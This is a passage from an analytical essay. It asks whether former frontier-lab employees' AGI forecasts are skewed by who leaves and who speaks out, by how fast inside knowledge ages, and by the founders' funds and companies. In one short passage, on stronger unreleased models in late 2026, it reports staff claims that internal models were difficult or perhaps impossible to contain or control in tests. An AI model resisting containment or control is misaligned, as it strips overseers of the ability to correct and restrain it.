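Many of the well-known former employees also know one another or draw on the same material. Sutskever and Leike led the OpenAI team that Aschenbrenner joined, and Kokotajlo worked on policy at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed the same open letter. Benton was about to join METR, whose later study of Anthropic was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's November forecast. These ties aren't suspicious, since people with the same worries tend to find each other, but they make the group's agreement weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected people.

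A standard statistical formula estimates how much correlated errors reduce the value of having more forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally good and every pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number above two. The 0.5 is only an example, because nobody has enough resolved AGI forecasts to measure the real correlation.

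People who worked together don't always agree, though. Sutskever and Aschenbrenner were on the same team, but Sutskever's range for human-like learning begins three years after the date Aschenbrenner called "strikingly plausible" for automated researchers. Agreement between them would have been more informative than agreement between Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who share a model.

### Why selection could run the other way

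In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and gives voice a better chance of working. Hirschman also saw that exit works badly when an organisation's product affects everybody, because people who leave still have to live with the results. An OpenAI researcher who expects dangerous AGI in 2028 will be exposed to it in any other job too, and may decide to stay because people at the lab could still make it safer.

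Some people who take AGI very seriously choose to stay at frontier labs or join them. Hubinger and Selsam both published their fears without resigning, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board despite his own fears. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He had led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, that investigated whether powerful AI would come soon and whether it would be dangerous.

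Employees who think their company is about to build AGI also have a stronger financial reason to stay than doubters do, because they presumably expect their unvested shares to be worth a great deal. Ho, a doubter who left OpenAI, fits this pattern, but Coxon expected superhuman AI soon and gave up his Anthropic shares anyway.

Researchers who doubt that AGI is near also have less to announce when they leave. Someone who thinks AGI is 25 years away may leave for a university, a start-up or a better salary without press coverage. Karpathy and Sutskever gave later dates, but they were already famous, and both did so in long interviews more than a year after leaving OpenAI.

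These arguments mostly concern the first filter, and reversing it may not be enough to correct the public's impression. In the 1,000-person example, suppose that 5% of people with short timelines leave, compared with 10% of the others, but that a fifth of the leavers with short timelines speak publicly, compared with 1% of the other leavers. On average, that gives two speakers with short timelines and 0.8 without. About 71% of speakers would then expect AGI within three years, although most of the people who left would not.

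Leaving a lab doesn't always mean leaving the industry. Coxon left OpenAI and later Anthropic, and so would appear twice in a count of departures, although only the second departure led to a famous warning.

### What serving staff expect

The obvious check is to ask the people who stayed. Anthropic did this in August 2026, shortly before Coxon resigned. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults answered mostly the same questions. The results appear in a report by Anthropic's own economics researchers and outside economists, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*:

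| By 2030 | Anthropic staff | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect that AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
| Expect that AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover | 75% | 28% |

Coxon's belief that AI was nearly able to do his job doesn't look unusual beside these figures. If more than half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to do most of their own work within about four years, a former employee who says something similar is expressing a common view there, and the filters have introduced little distortion.

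However, the survey doesn't give a date for AGI. An AI that could do 80% of someone's work would still leave a person in the job, and a Nobel-level discovery could come from a system that is brilliant at chemistry and poor at everything else. Both capabilities fall well short of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The respondents also all worked for one company and were answering their employer's questions. People often join that company because they expect AI to be enormously important. Coxon's remarks about OpenAI's staff suggest that they might have answered differently.

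A survey from 2026 cannot show whether people who left in 2024 held unusual views at the time. Judging by Toner's account of opinion in the labs that year, Saunders and Kokotajlo had some of the shortest timelines. They may well have been a selected group when they spoke, and opinion in the labs may have moved towards theirs afterwards. If so, there was a selection effect, but it did not make their forecasts wrong.

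Companies have also asked much smaller groups of staff more pointed questions. Anthropic wanted to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers, but the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company's conclusion therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. One of them had never directly answered whether the model had less than a 50% chance of filling such a job within three months. If 5% of staff held a view, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 44% of the time. The question was good because it concerned a specific job and a near date, but it needed many more respondents.

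Employees who repeat a public forecast add no information to it, even if their answers are anonymous and sincere. In April 2023 the AI company Conjecture asked its employees when they expected AGI. *Conjecture internal survey* reports 18 usable answers from 23 respondents, most of them either 2030 or 2035. The public forecasting site Metaculus was showing 2031 at the time, which probably influenced the answers, according to the write-up.

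### Comparison with outside forecasters

People outside the labs give much later dates, even for a similar milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions. Its spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

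In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the chances for each year by 80%, to account for the possibility of no agreement this century, gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That puts the overall median in the 2050s or early 2060s. This is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

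| Who | When | What AI could do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's experts | April–May 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| The panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | About 40% by 2047 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown |

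TED-AI is harder to meet than the panel's definition in that it requires AI to match top experts, not just very good professionals, but easier in that it sets no limit on cost. Neither difference comes close to explaining the gap. The dates of the forecasts explain some of it, because the panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic. But in January Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already the end of 2030, about two decades before the year the panel's experts gave.

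The wording of the panel's AGI question may have pushed its forecasts later. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that the institute had asked in an earlier question what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The AGI question has a milder version of the same problem. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2040. A footnote also defines AGI more strictly, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so respondents may have used different definitions.

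A stronger reason to doubt the panel is that it underestimated near-term progress. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel expected over eight months had arrived within three weeks. The panel could still be right about 2050, but this error makes it hard to treat its forecasts as the neutral standard from which former insiders deviate.

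Leaving a lab also doesn't explain why the AI Futures Project's forecasts differ from the panel's. Lifland never worked at a frontier lab, yet his dates are much closer to Kokotajlo's than to the panel's. The two work together, so his views aren't independent of Kokotajlo's, but they show that someone can expect AGI soon without having resigned from OpenAI.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts by 13 named people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, using a roughly common definition: AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, the dates forecast by Kokotajlo, Amodei (who runs a lab) and Metaculus (which is open to anyone) moved later. Between January and April 2026, everybody on the list who revised a forecast moved it earlier. People inside, outside and formerly inside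 the labs evidently reacted to the same events.

This is mild evidence that the forecasts respond more to public progress than to anyone's employment history. But the tracker includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts, so Hinton and Sutskever, who gave only wide ranges, don't appear. FutureSearch also admits that its common definition doesn't fit some of the included people well.

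The comparisons suggest that the views of people at labs differ from those of outsiders far more than leavers' views differ from those of colleagues who stayed. The most important selection effect may therefore be the one Lifland allowed for in 2021, the decision to join a lab, because it shapes the mix of opinions among everyone who could later leave.

### Bengio's call to resign

In his open letter *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked lab employees who put safety first to leave. He accepts that people have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build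 safer AI. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked time and people.

If many people follow his advice, the mix of views will change among both the remaining staff and the former employees who speak publicly, even if nobody changes their mind. In the 1,000-person example, 180 of the 940 researchers who remain after the first departures, or 19%, expect AGI within three years. Suppose 50 of those 180 resign because of the letter and a fifth of the 50 speak publicly. The share expecting AGI within three years falls to 15% among remaining staff and rises from 67% to 88% among those who speak publicly. A newspaper could then wrongly report that former insiders were growing more alarmed while current researchers were growing less so.

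The size of the effect depends on how many people who are concerned about safety also expect AGI soon. Bengio addressed people who prioritise safety, and some of them may think AGI is decades away. His letter could also make each departure less informative. When a researcher resigns without prompting, outsiders may reasonably wonder what they saw, but a public appeal from one of the field's most famous scientists would be enough to explain dozens of resignations that followed it.

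Staying at a lab may also change what people believe. Bengio says that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and told himself that any catastrophe was remote. Employees who do the same would end up with later dates or less fear than the evidence justifies, and leavers would seem unusual partly because they had stopped doing this. Coxon, in a passage that Bengio quotes, told TIME that his colleagues instead had an attitude of "almost resignation." He said they saw the danger but thought the race would happen anyway, so they kept working and tried to make their own part safe. People who think this way might give the same timeline as Coxon if asked privately.

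### What would settle the question

A good study would ask all the technical staff at several labs the same question: how likely is AGI, under a fixed definition, by particular years? An independent organisation would have to hold the answers, so that employees could be honest and researchers could later see how those who left had answered while employed. Comparing the answers that leavers and stayers gave before anyone resigned would separate selection from any change of mind after leaving. Kokotajlo's nearly identical dates from before and after his resignation are a rare public example of such a record, but one person's record can't show who tends to leave.

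The study would also have to report how many people declined to answer. GovAI, an AI governance research group, asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society about safety practices, and its *New Survey* reports that 51 replied.

Researchers would need only about 80 people in each group to distinguish reliably between a view held by 20% of one group and 40% of the other. Far fewer than 80 well-known former insiders have published timelines, so most of the leavers in the sample would have to be people who haven't shared theirs publicly. They are the most useful people to ask because they chose to leave but not to speak out. If their timelines resemble those of staff who stayed, the distortion comes from who chooses to speak, and if they resemble the timelines reported in newspapers, it comes from who chooses to leave.

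## How quickly inside knowledge goes out of date

Even a representative group of former employees would know their labs only as they were when they left. Some of what they learned loses its value within months, when the company releases the model it concerns, but some stays useful for years.

### Five kinds of inside knowledge

Lab staff may know how an unreleased model performs, what researchers plan to try, how much computing power the company has ordered and what their colleagues believe. They also acquire practised judgement about which ideas tend to work. The estimates below are rough, because only a few cases have clear dates:

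| What the person knows | How long it stays private | How long it helps with forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Results from an unreleased model | About 3–10 months | Until a better model arrives, usually within a year |
| Research methods and plans | About 6–12 months, longer for the details | Several years if the method works |
| Computing plans | Months to a year | 2–4 years, unless the company changes them |
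| Colleagues' beliefs | Weeks to months | Less than a year when progress is fast |
| Practised judgement | Indefinitely, because nobody can publish it | Years for general lessons, months for impressions of current models |

An employee who left OpenAI when GPT-4 finished its main training had a head start on the public of about seven months, until March 2023, when anyone could pay to try the model.

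Companies can't easily hide big data centres, which need land, electricity and outside money, but they can keep secret how they divide their chips between training, experiments and customers. They can also change their plans. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Someone who left in October knowing the old date would have had outdated information within weeks. A delay of that size hardly affects an AGI forecast, but it matters for predicting the next model's release.

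Labs sometimes publish their own staff's beliefs and other internal facts. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an internal survey of 18 researchers, one of whom thought that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Reviewing a similar survey in May, METR (2026) noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, so even fresh knowledge of colleagues' beliefs can mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported data to show that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Once that figure was published, any former employee who already knew it no longer had an advantage over outsiders.

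Judgement built on experience stays useful longer than other inside knowledge, but some of it still goes out of date. Karpathy's 15 years of watching predictions fail are still useful, but his low opinion of coding agents in October 2025 was out of date by December.

### OpenAI's reasoning research

In November 2023, within a week after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had written to the board about a discovery known as Q*. Some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough towards AGI, although the model solved maths problems only at grade-school level. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and was meant to make models much better at reasoning. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024.

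Saunders and Karpathy left in February 2024, seven months before the release. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left five months before it, and Sutskever four. Outsiders don't know how much each of them had seen, though a chief scientist presumably saw a great deal. Someone who left early in 2024 with full knowledge of the project would have lost the advantage in stages:

| What the leaver could have known | When outsiders could know it |
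|---|---|
| OpenAI had a promising method for reasoning | November 2023, from an unconfirmed press report |
| The method produced very good results in maths and programming | September 2024 |
| Results kept improving with more training and more time to think | September 2024, when OpenAI published the curves |
| How to train such a model, in enough detail to copy | January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method |

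When Saunders testified, five days after o1's release, he used the model as evidence. Most of what a forecaster would want to know about it was already public. The training details, which were still secret, would have helped a rival company a great deal but would have added little to a three-year timeline.

Before the release, though, the secret may have been much more useful than a seven-month head start suggests. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox considers it possible that reasoning models such as o1 shortened the doubling time of AI's time horizons from around seven months to around 3.5. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 35, while doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by about 1,250. Anyone who knew in early 2024 that the trend was about to steepen that much could have made a far better forecast than the public.

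But no departing employee is likely to have known it. Even someone who had seen a promising method and some good results would have had to guess how they would affect the trend. Kokotajlo's median forecast stayed at about 2027 from November 2023 to June 2024, while the project was still secret, so if he learned about it, it barely changed his forecast.

### What staff have said about the gap

Former employees rarely say how far ahead the internal models were when they left. One of the clearest statements from 2024 came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who said in June that the models inside the labs were not that far ahead of what the public could use for free. She announced her departure in September, less than two weeks after the release of o1.

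Her "not that far ahead" remark is reasonable if she was thinking in months. OpenAI was already working on o1, the model that impressed Saunders so much, but the public got it three months later. A gap of a few months can still include an important discovery, so her remark doesn't settle how much an insider's knowledge was worth.

Confidentiality probably explains much of the silence about the gap between unreleased and public models. A former employee who quantified it would have to describe an unreleased model, at least indirectly. Coxon had very recent knowledge when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but he supported his warning with progress that was already public. Some insiders may not know how large the gap is. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

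Release dates are therefore the best remaining public guide to the gap in 2023 and 2024. The public waited seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, which suggests that Narayanan and colleagues were roughly right that private information put insiders only months ahead. But the length of the wait doesn't measure how much better the unreleased models were.

### Stronger unreleased models in late 2026

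The gap seems to have widened since then. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

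Mills doesn't say how many months ahead the models are or how much better they score on tests, but some of their work is public. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. According to the same report, the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. If a former employee was keeping a secret in November 2026, it was therefore probably not a finished AGI.

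Some staff want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make inside knowledge go out of date more slowly. OpenAI revealed o1 because it wanted to sell it, but a company that never releases a model doesn't have that reason to reveal it. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, but that the company might slow down or hold back. If either company delays a release, its staff will know things that the public doesn't for longer.

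A simple calculation shows who gains from a wider gap. Suppose that a lab's best internal model is always a fixed number of months ahead of its public one, and that a leaver learns nothing new after leaving:

| Time since leaving | Head start left if the gap is 3 months | Head start left if the gap is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 8 months | None | 4 months |
| 31 months | None | None |

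The last row fits Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI 31 months before the Axios report. He has no head start on the public whether the gap is three months or a year, but the wider gap puts him further behind current employees, so his old job is a weaker guide to what the labs have now. Someone who left in September or October 2026 could know a great deal that the public doesn't, although a confidentiality agreement would cover much of it.

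Former employees also lose the chance to use the models as the labs do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that the companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A former employee with a normal subscription might underestimate what even a public model can do at that scale.

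### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can get inside information without waiting for somebody to resign. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

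The main measurement came from AECI, an Anthropic index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The score of the company's best models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year of progress at the new pace would have taken nearly two years at the old one.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the speed-up could be smaller for messier work.

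Private scores from internal models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz explains that one could argue this from public models alone.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. One researcher said in an interview that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run. AI now does that work, so the researcher tries more of them. Another researcher sometimes gives agents ten ideas at once.

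The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 depends on a guess that AI caused 80% of the increase in the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that to the original pace of 1 gives about 1.7. If AI caused only half the increase, the figure would be about 1.45. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out, a public curve supports the 1.9, but outsiders have much less evidence for the 80%. METR could publish the trend in internal scores and some of the evidence about AI's contribution, but not its estimates of algorithmic progress or the key figures on research inputs.

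METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the cuts leave readers relying on METR's judgement, much as they have to rely on Kokotajlo's when he mentions "private info". METR is easier to trust because it had negotiated the right to say which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

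Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

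Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, tried to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Her argument, from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both computation and better algorithms. If total progress doubles while computation grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
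2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, the increase in work must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure might be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the calculated figure. But this agreement depends on the assumption in step 2. If researchers' work counted for only a third and chips for two-thirds, the required increase would be 8 to 27 times (the cube of 2 to 3), even before allowing for harder ideas.

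METR's report changed Kokotajlo's forecast more than his own time at OpenAI could have, because he left in April 2024, 18 months before Anthropic sped up. On METR's estimate, the 31 months after he left contained about 43 months of progress at Anthropic's old rate, so his inside knowledge went out of date faster than it would have at that rate. METR's evidence will go out of date too, because it describes Anthropic before two measures that Amodei announced on the same day: a delay to its next model, and a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one.

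### Friends who still work there

Former insiders can reply that they still have friends at the labs, go to the same parties and hear about results long before the public does. Aschenbrenner's gossip and Kokotajlo's "private info" probably reached them this way.

The speed-up at Anthropic was a good test of how much such contacts help, and they don't seem to have helped Kokotajlo much. In August 2026, when it had been under way for about ten months, he still thought a speed-up that large was very unlikely. Perhaps his friends didn't know about it, didn't tell him or worked at other companies. He may also have heard about it and not believed it, since he thought lab staff probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

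Mowshowitz attributes the failure mostly to people not believing insiders, who had been "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had nevertheless expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz's criticism is fair but easier to make in hindsight. Excited employees would probably say that progress was speeding up in many years when it wasn't, and before METR's study outsiders had few ways to tell whether they were right.

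Private conversations have other problems as evidence. Someone who resigned in alarm is likely to have alarmed friends, so a wider circle of contacts may not correct the selection effect as it is supposed to. Labs also restrict secrets to particular teams, so a friend may be repeating a rumour about another team's project. If three former employees hear the same rumour, a journalist who interviews them all will seem to have three sources. The friend is usually breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the former employee can't reveal the details anyone would need to check the story.

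Q* is an example of how inside talk can become distorted. Within days, a model that could solve children's maths problems became the supposed reason OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive. The Verge then reported, citing its own source, that the board had never received a letter about a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. The underlying research turned out to be important, but someone relying on the rumour in November 2023 would have had little idea what OpenAI had built or when it would matter.

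Reporters can reduce some of these problems by talking to many people and comparing their accounts, as Axios did. A former insider could also say, without naming anyone, how many people a claim came from, what kind of work they do and when they last saw the model. Listeners could then at least tell a recent test result from a months-old rumour.

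## Companies, funds and nonprofits founded on a timeline belief

After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Sutskever a company and Kokotajlo a nonprofit. Each venture makes more sense on some AGI timelines than on others. The founders could lose money or reputation if they are wrong, which is a reason to think they mean what they say. But they also need investors, staff or donors to share their beliefs, and people may start ventures that suit opinions they already hold.

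### Situational Awareness LP

Aschenbrenner named his fund after the essay in which he argued for AGI by 2027. The blogger kiankyars (2026), who reviewed the fund's website and filings, dates its founding to September 2024. Its first big investors were Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Gross also co-founded Sutskever's company that year, so he backed two people whose forecasts differ by years.

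The fund began with companies that supply the AI labs. 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026) lists its main bets in order: the chipmaker Nvidia, then electricity, then memory chips and, in 2026, the labs themselves. The table combines the returns in Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, with the latest quarter from Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*:

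| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at the start of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 67% | $167 |
| July–September 2025 | 33% | $222 |
| October–December 2025 | 56% | $346 |
| January–June 2026 | 439% | $1,868 |
| July–September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

Early investors were still far ahead in September, but anyone who joined at the end of June 2026 had lost almost two-thirds of their money. The table doesn't cover October, when AI shares fell sharply again.

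The July losses were so large because the fund had invested with borrowed money. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. At three dollars, a 25% fall in the shares would wipe out that capital. Some of the fund's main holdings fell by 30%, the banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold most of the listed shares to Citadel, a much bigger hedge fund, at more than 10% below the market price. The fund had peaked at $45 billion, by most accounts, and about $10 billion was left.

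According to 虎嗅网, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran blamed the effect of conviction on the size of the bets, not the bet on AI itself. 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) reports that Elon Musk mocked the fund, then agreed with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence but said that timing mattered enormously for an investor.

### What the filings leave out

American investment managers who control at least $100 million of certain listed securities must report them on Form 13F. They have 45 days after the end of each quarter to file, according to *August 4 2026 SKRC Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Seward & Kissel. The latest public record of a portfolio can therefore be up to four and a half months out of date.

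The fund's latest filing covers 30 September 2026. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. It also lists stakes of $11–39 million each in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi, and options that would pay off if certain cloud, memory and power shares rose. SharonAI lost 58% of its value in October. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares through October, it lost about $255 million on them, but the filing is too early to show whether it did.

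Those five stakes came to about $530 million, or roughly 5% of a $10 billion fund. The filing did not include the fund's biggest investment, Anthropic, because the company was still private in September. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts that stake at an estimated $5 billion shortly before Anthropic went public in November. The stake should appear in the next filing, due in February, if the fund still owns it at the end of December.

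Form 13F also leaves out borrowing, bets on falling prices made by selling borrowed shares, and most shares listed abroad, such as those of the memory maker SK Hynix in Seoul. It does include options, but managers report each one at the value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what they paid for it. For the end of March 2026, the data site Arkolith counts $3.9 billion of shares, $1.4 billion of call options, which gain when prices rise, and $8.5 billion of put options, which gain when prices fall. Adding these figures together greatly overstates the money invested.

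Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* described the puts as an $8.5 billion bet against AI chips, which would be strange for someone who expected AGI in 2027. The puts could equally have been insurance for holdings that the form doesn't cover. His fund's heavy losses when chip shares fell four months later make it harder to believe that the puts were simply a bet against chips. Anyone inferring Aschenbrenner's timeline from these filings could easily mistake a short timeline for a long one, or the reverse.

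### Profits from chips and power

The fund's profits are good evidence that Aschenbrenner foresaw the boom in AI spending, but much weaker evidence that AGI is near. Bloom Energy, the fund's largest shareholding in March, supplies power equipment to data centres and earns the same whether or not a customer's model becomes AGI. Its shares can also rise simply because other investors expect more data centres.

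Suppose an investor gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The investor thinks a boom in chip and power shares is 95% likely if AGI is coming by then and 60% likely if it isn't. Seeing the boom should raise the investor's estimate from 20% to only about 28%.

Varun quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who credits the essay with four correct predictions: spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. Investors use the name "Leopold trade" for buying data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies. This trade could have profited from the infrastructure spending and the trouble at software firms even if AI had not outperformed PhDs.

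The July losses also had little to do with AGI. According to Roytburg, traders worried that AI spending wasn't bringing clear returns. Models were still improving, and METR later found that Anthropic's had been improving unusually fast since the previous October.

### The Anthropic stake and the November letter

Shares in a lab are a more direct bet on AGI, because a lab that built it could become extremely valuable. The fund first invested in Anthropic in early 2025, and 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that the investment's value has since risen about 14.8-fold.

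On 24 November 2026 Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter, which leaked. In it he predicts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He expects an AI researcher better than any human by the end of 2027, and superintelligence in 2028. He acknowledges that the curve behind the Claude percentages is a hypothesis that he did not fit to data.

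He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He describes two ways this could happen. In one, AI takes over about 3% of the roughly $30 trillion a year that the world pays white-collar workers. In the other, 50,000 business customers each pay about $20 million a year. Labs could conceivably do either with AI that falls well short of AGI, so the forecast could come true, and earn the fund a lot of money, without superintelligence arriving in 2028.

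*מכתב שדלף צופה קפיצת ענק בבינה המלאכותית ב־2027* (בליזובסקי, 2026) warns in its headline that the letter's author, Aschenbrenner, has a clear financial interest. The warning is fair, because he was predicting enormous growth for Anthropic while his fund held a stake in it worth billions. He was also talking to banks about borrowing again and considering raising new money in 2027. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, which is another reason to ask how independent his view of the company is.

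However, he held much the same view before he had any of these interests. The document that OpenAI objected to before dismissing him already mentioned planning for AGI by 2027–2028. So the fund can't explain why he came to expect AGI so soon, though it could make it harder for him to change his mind. It may also give him more reason than an essayist to rely on public information, because trading on a company's secrets can be illegal.

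### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Gross, who left a year later, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), investors put in $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and SSI had raised about $7 billion by July 2026. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, puts SSI's valuation at about $32 billion. The company has no revenue, and LinkedIn lists 33 employees, which makes the valuation nearly $1 billion per employee.

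SSI planned to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first. The plan works only if superintelligence arrives before investors' money or patience runs out. Seven billion dollars could pay SSI's small staff for decades, but large training runs could use it up in a few years. The plan is therefore consistent with much of Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years, and is mainly evidence against the far end.

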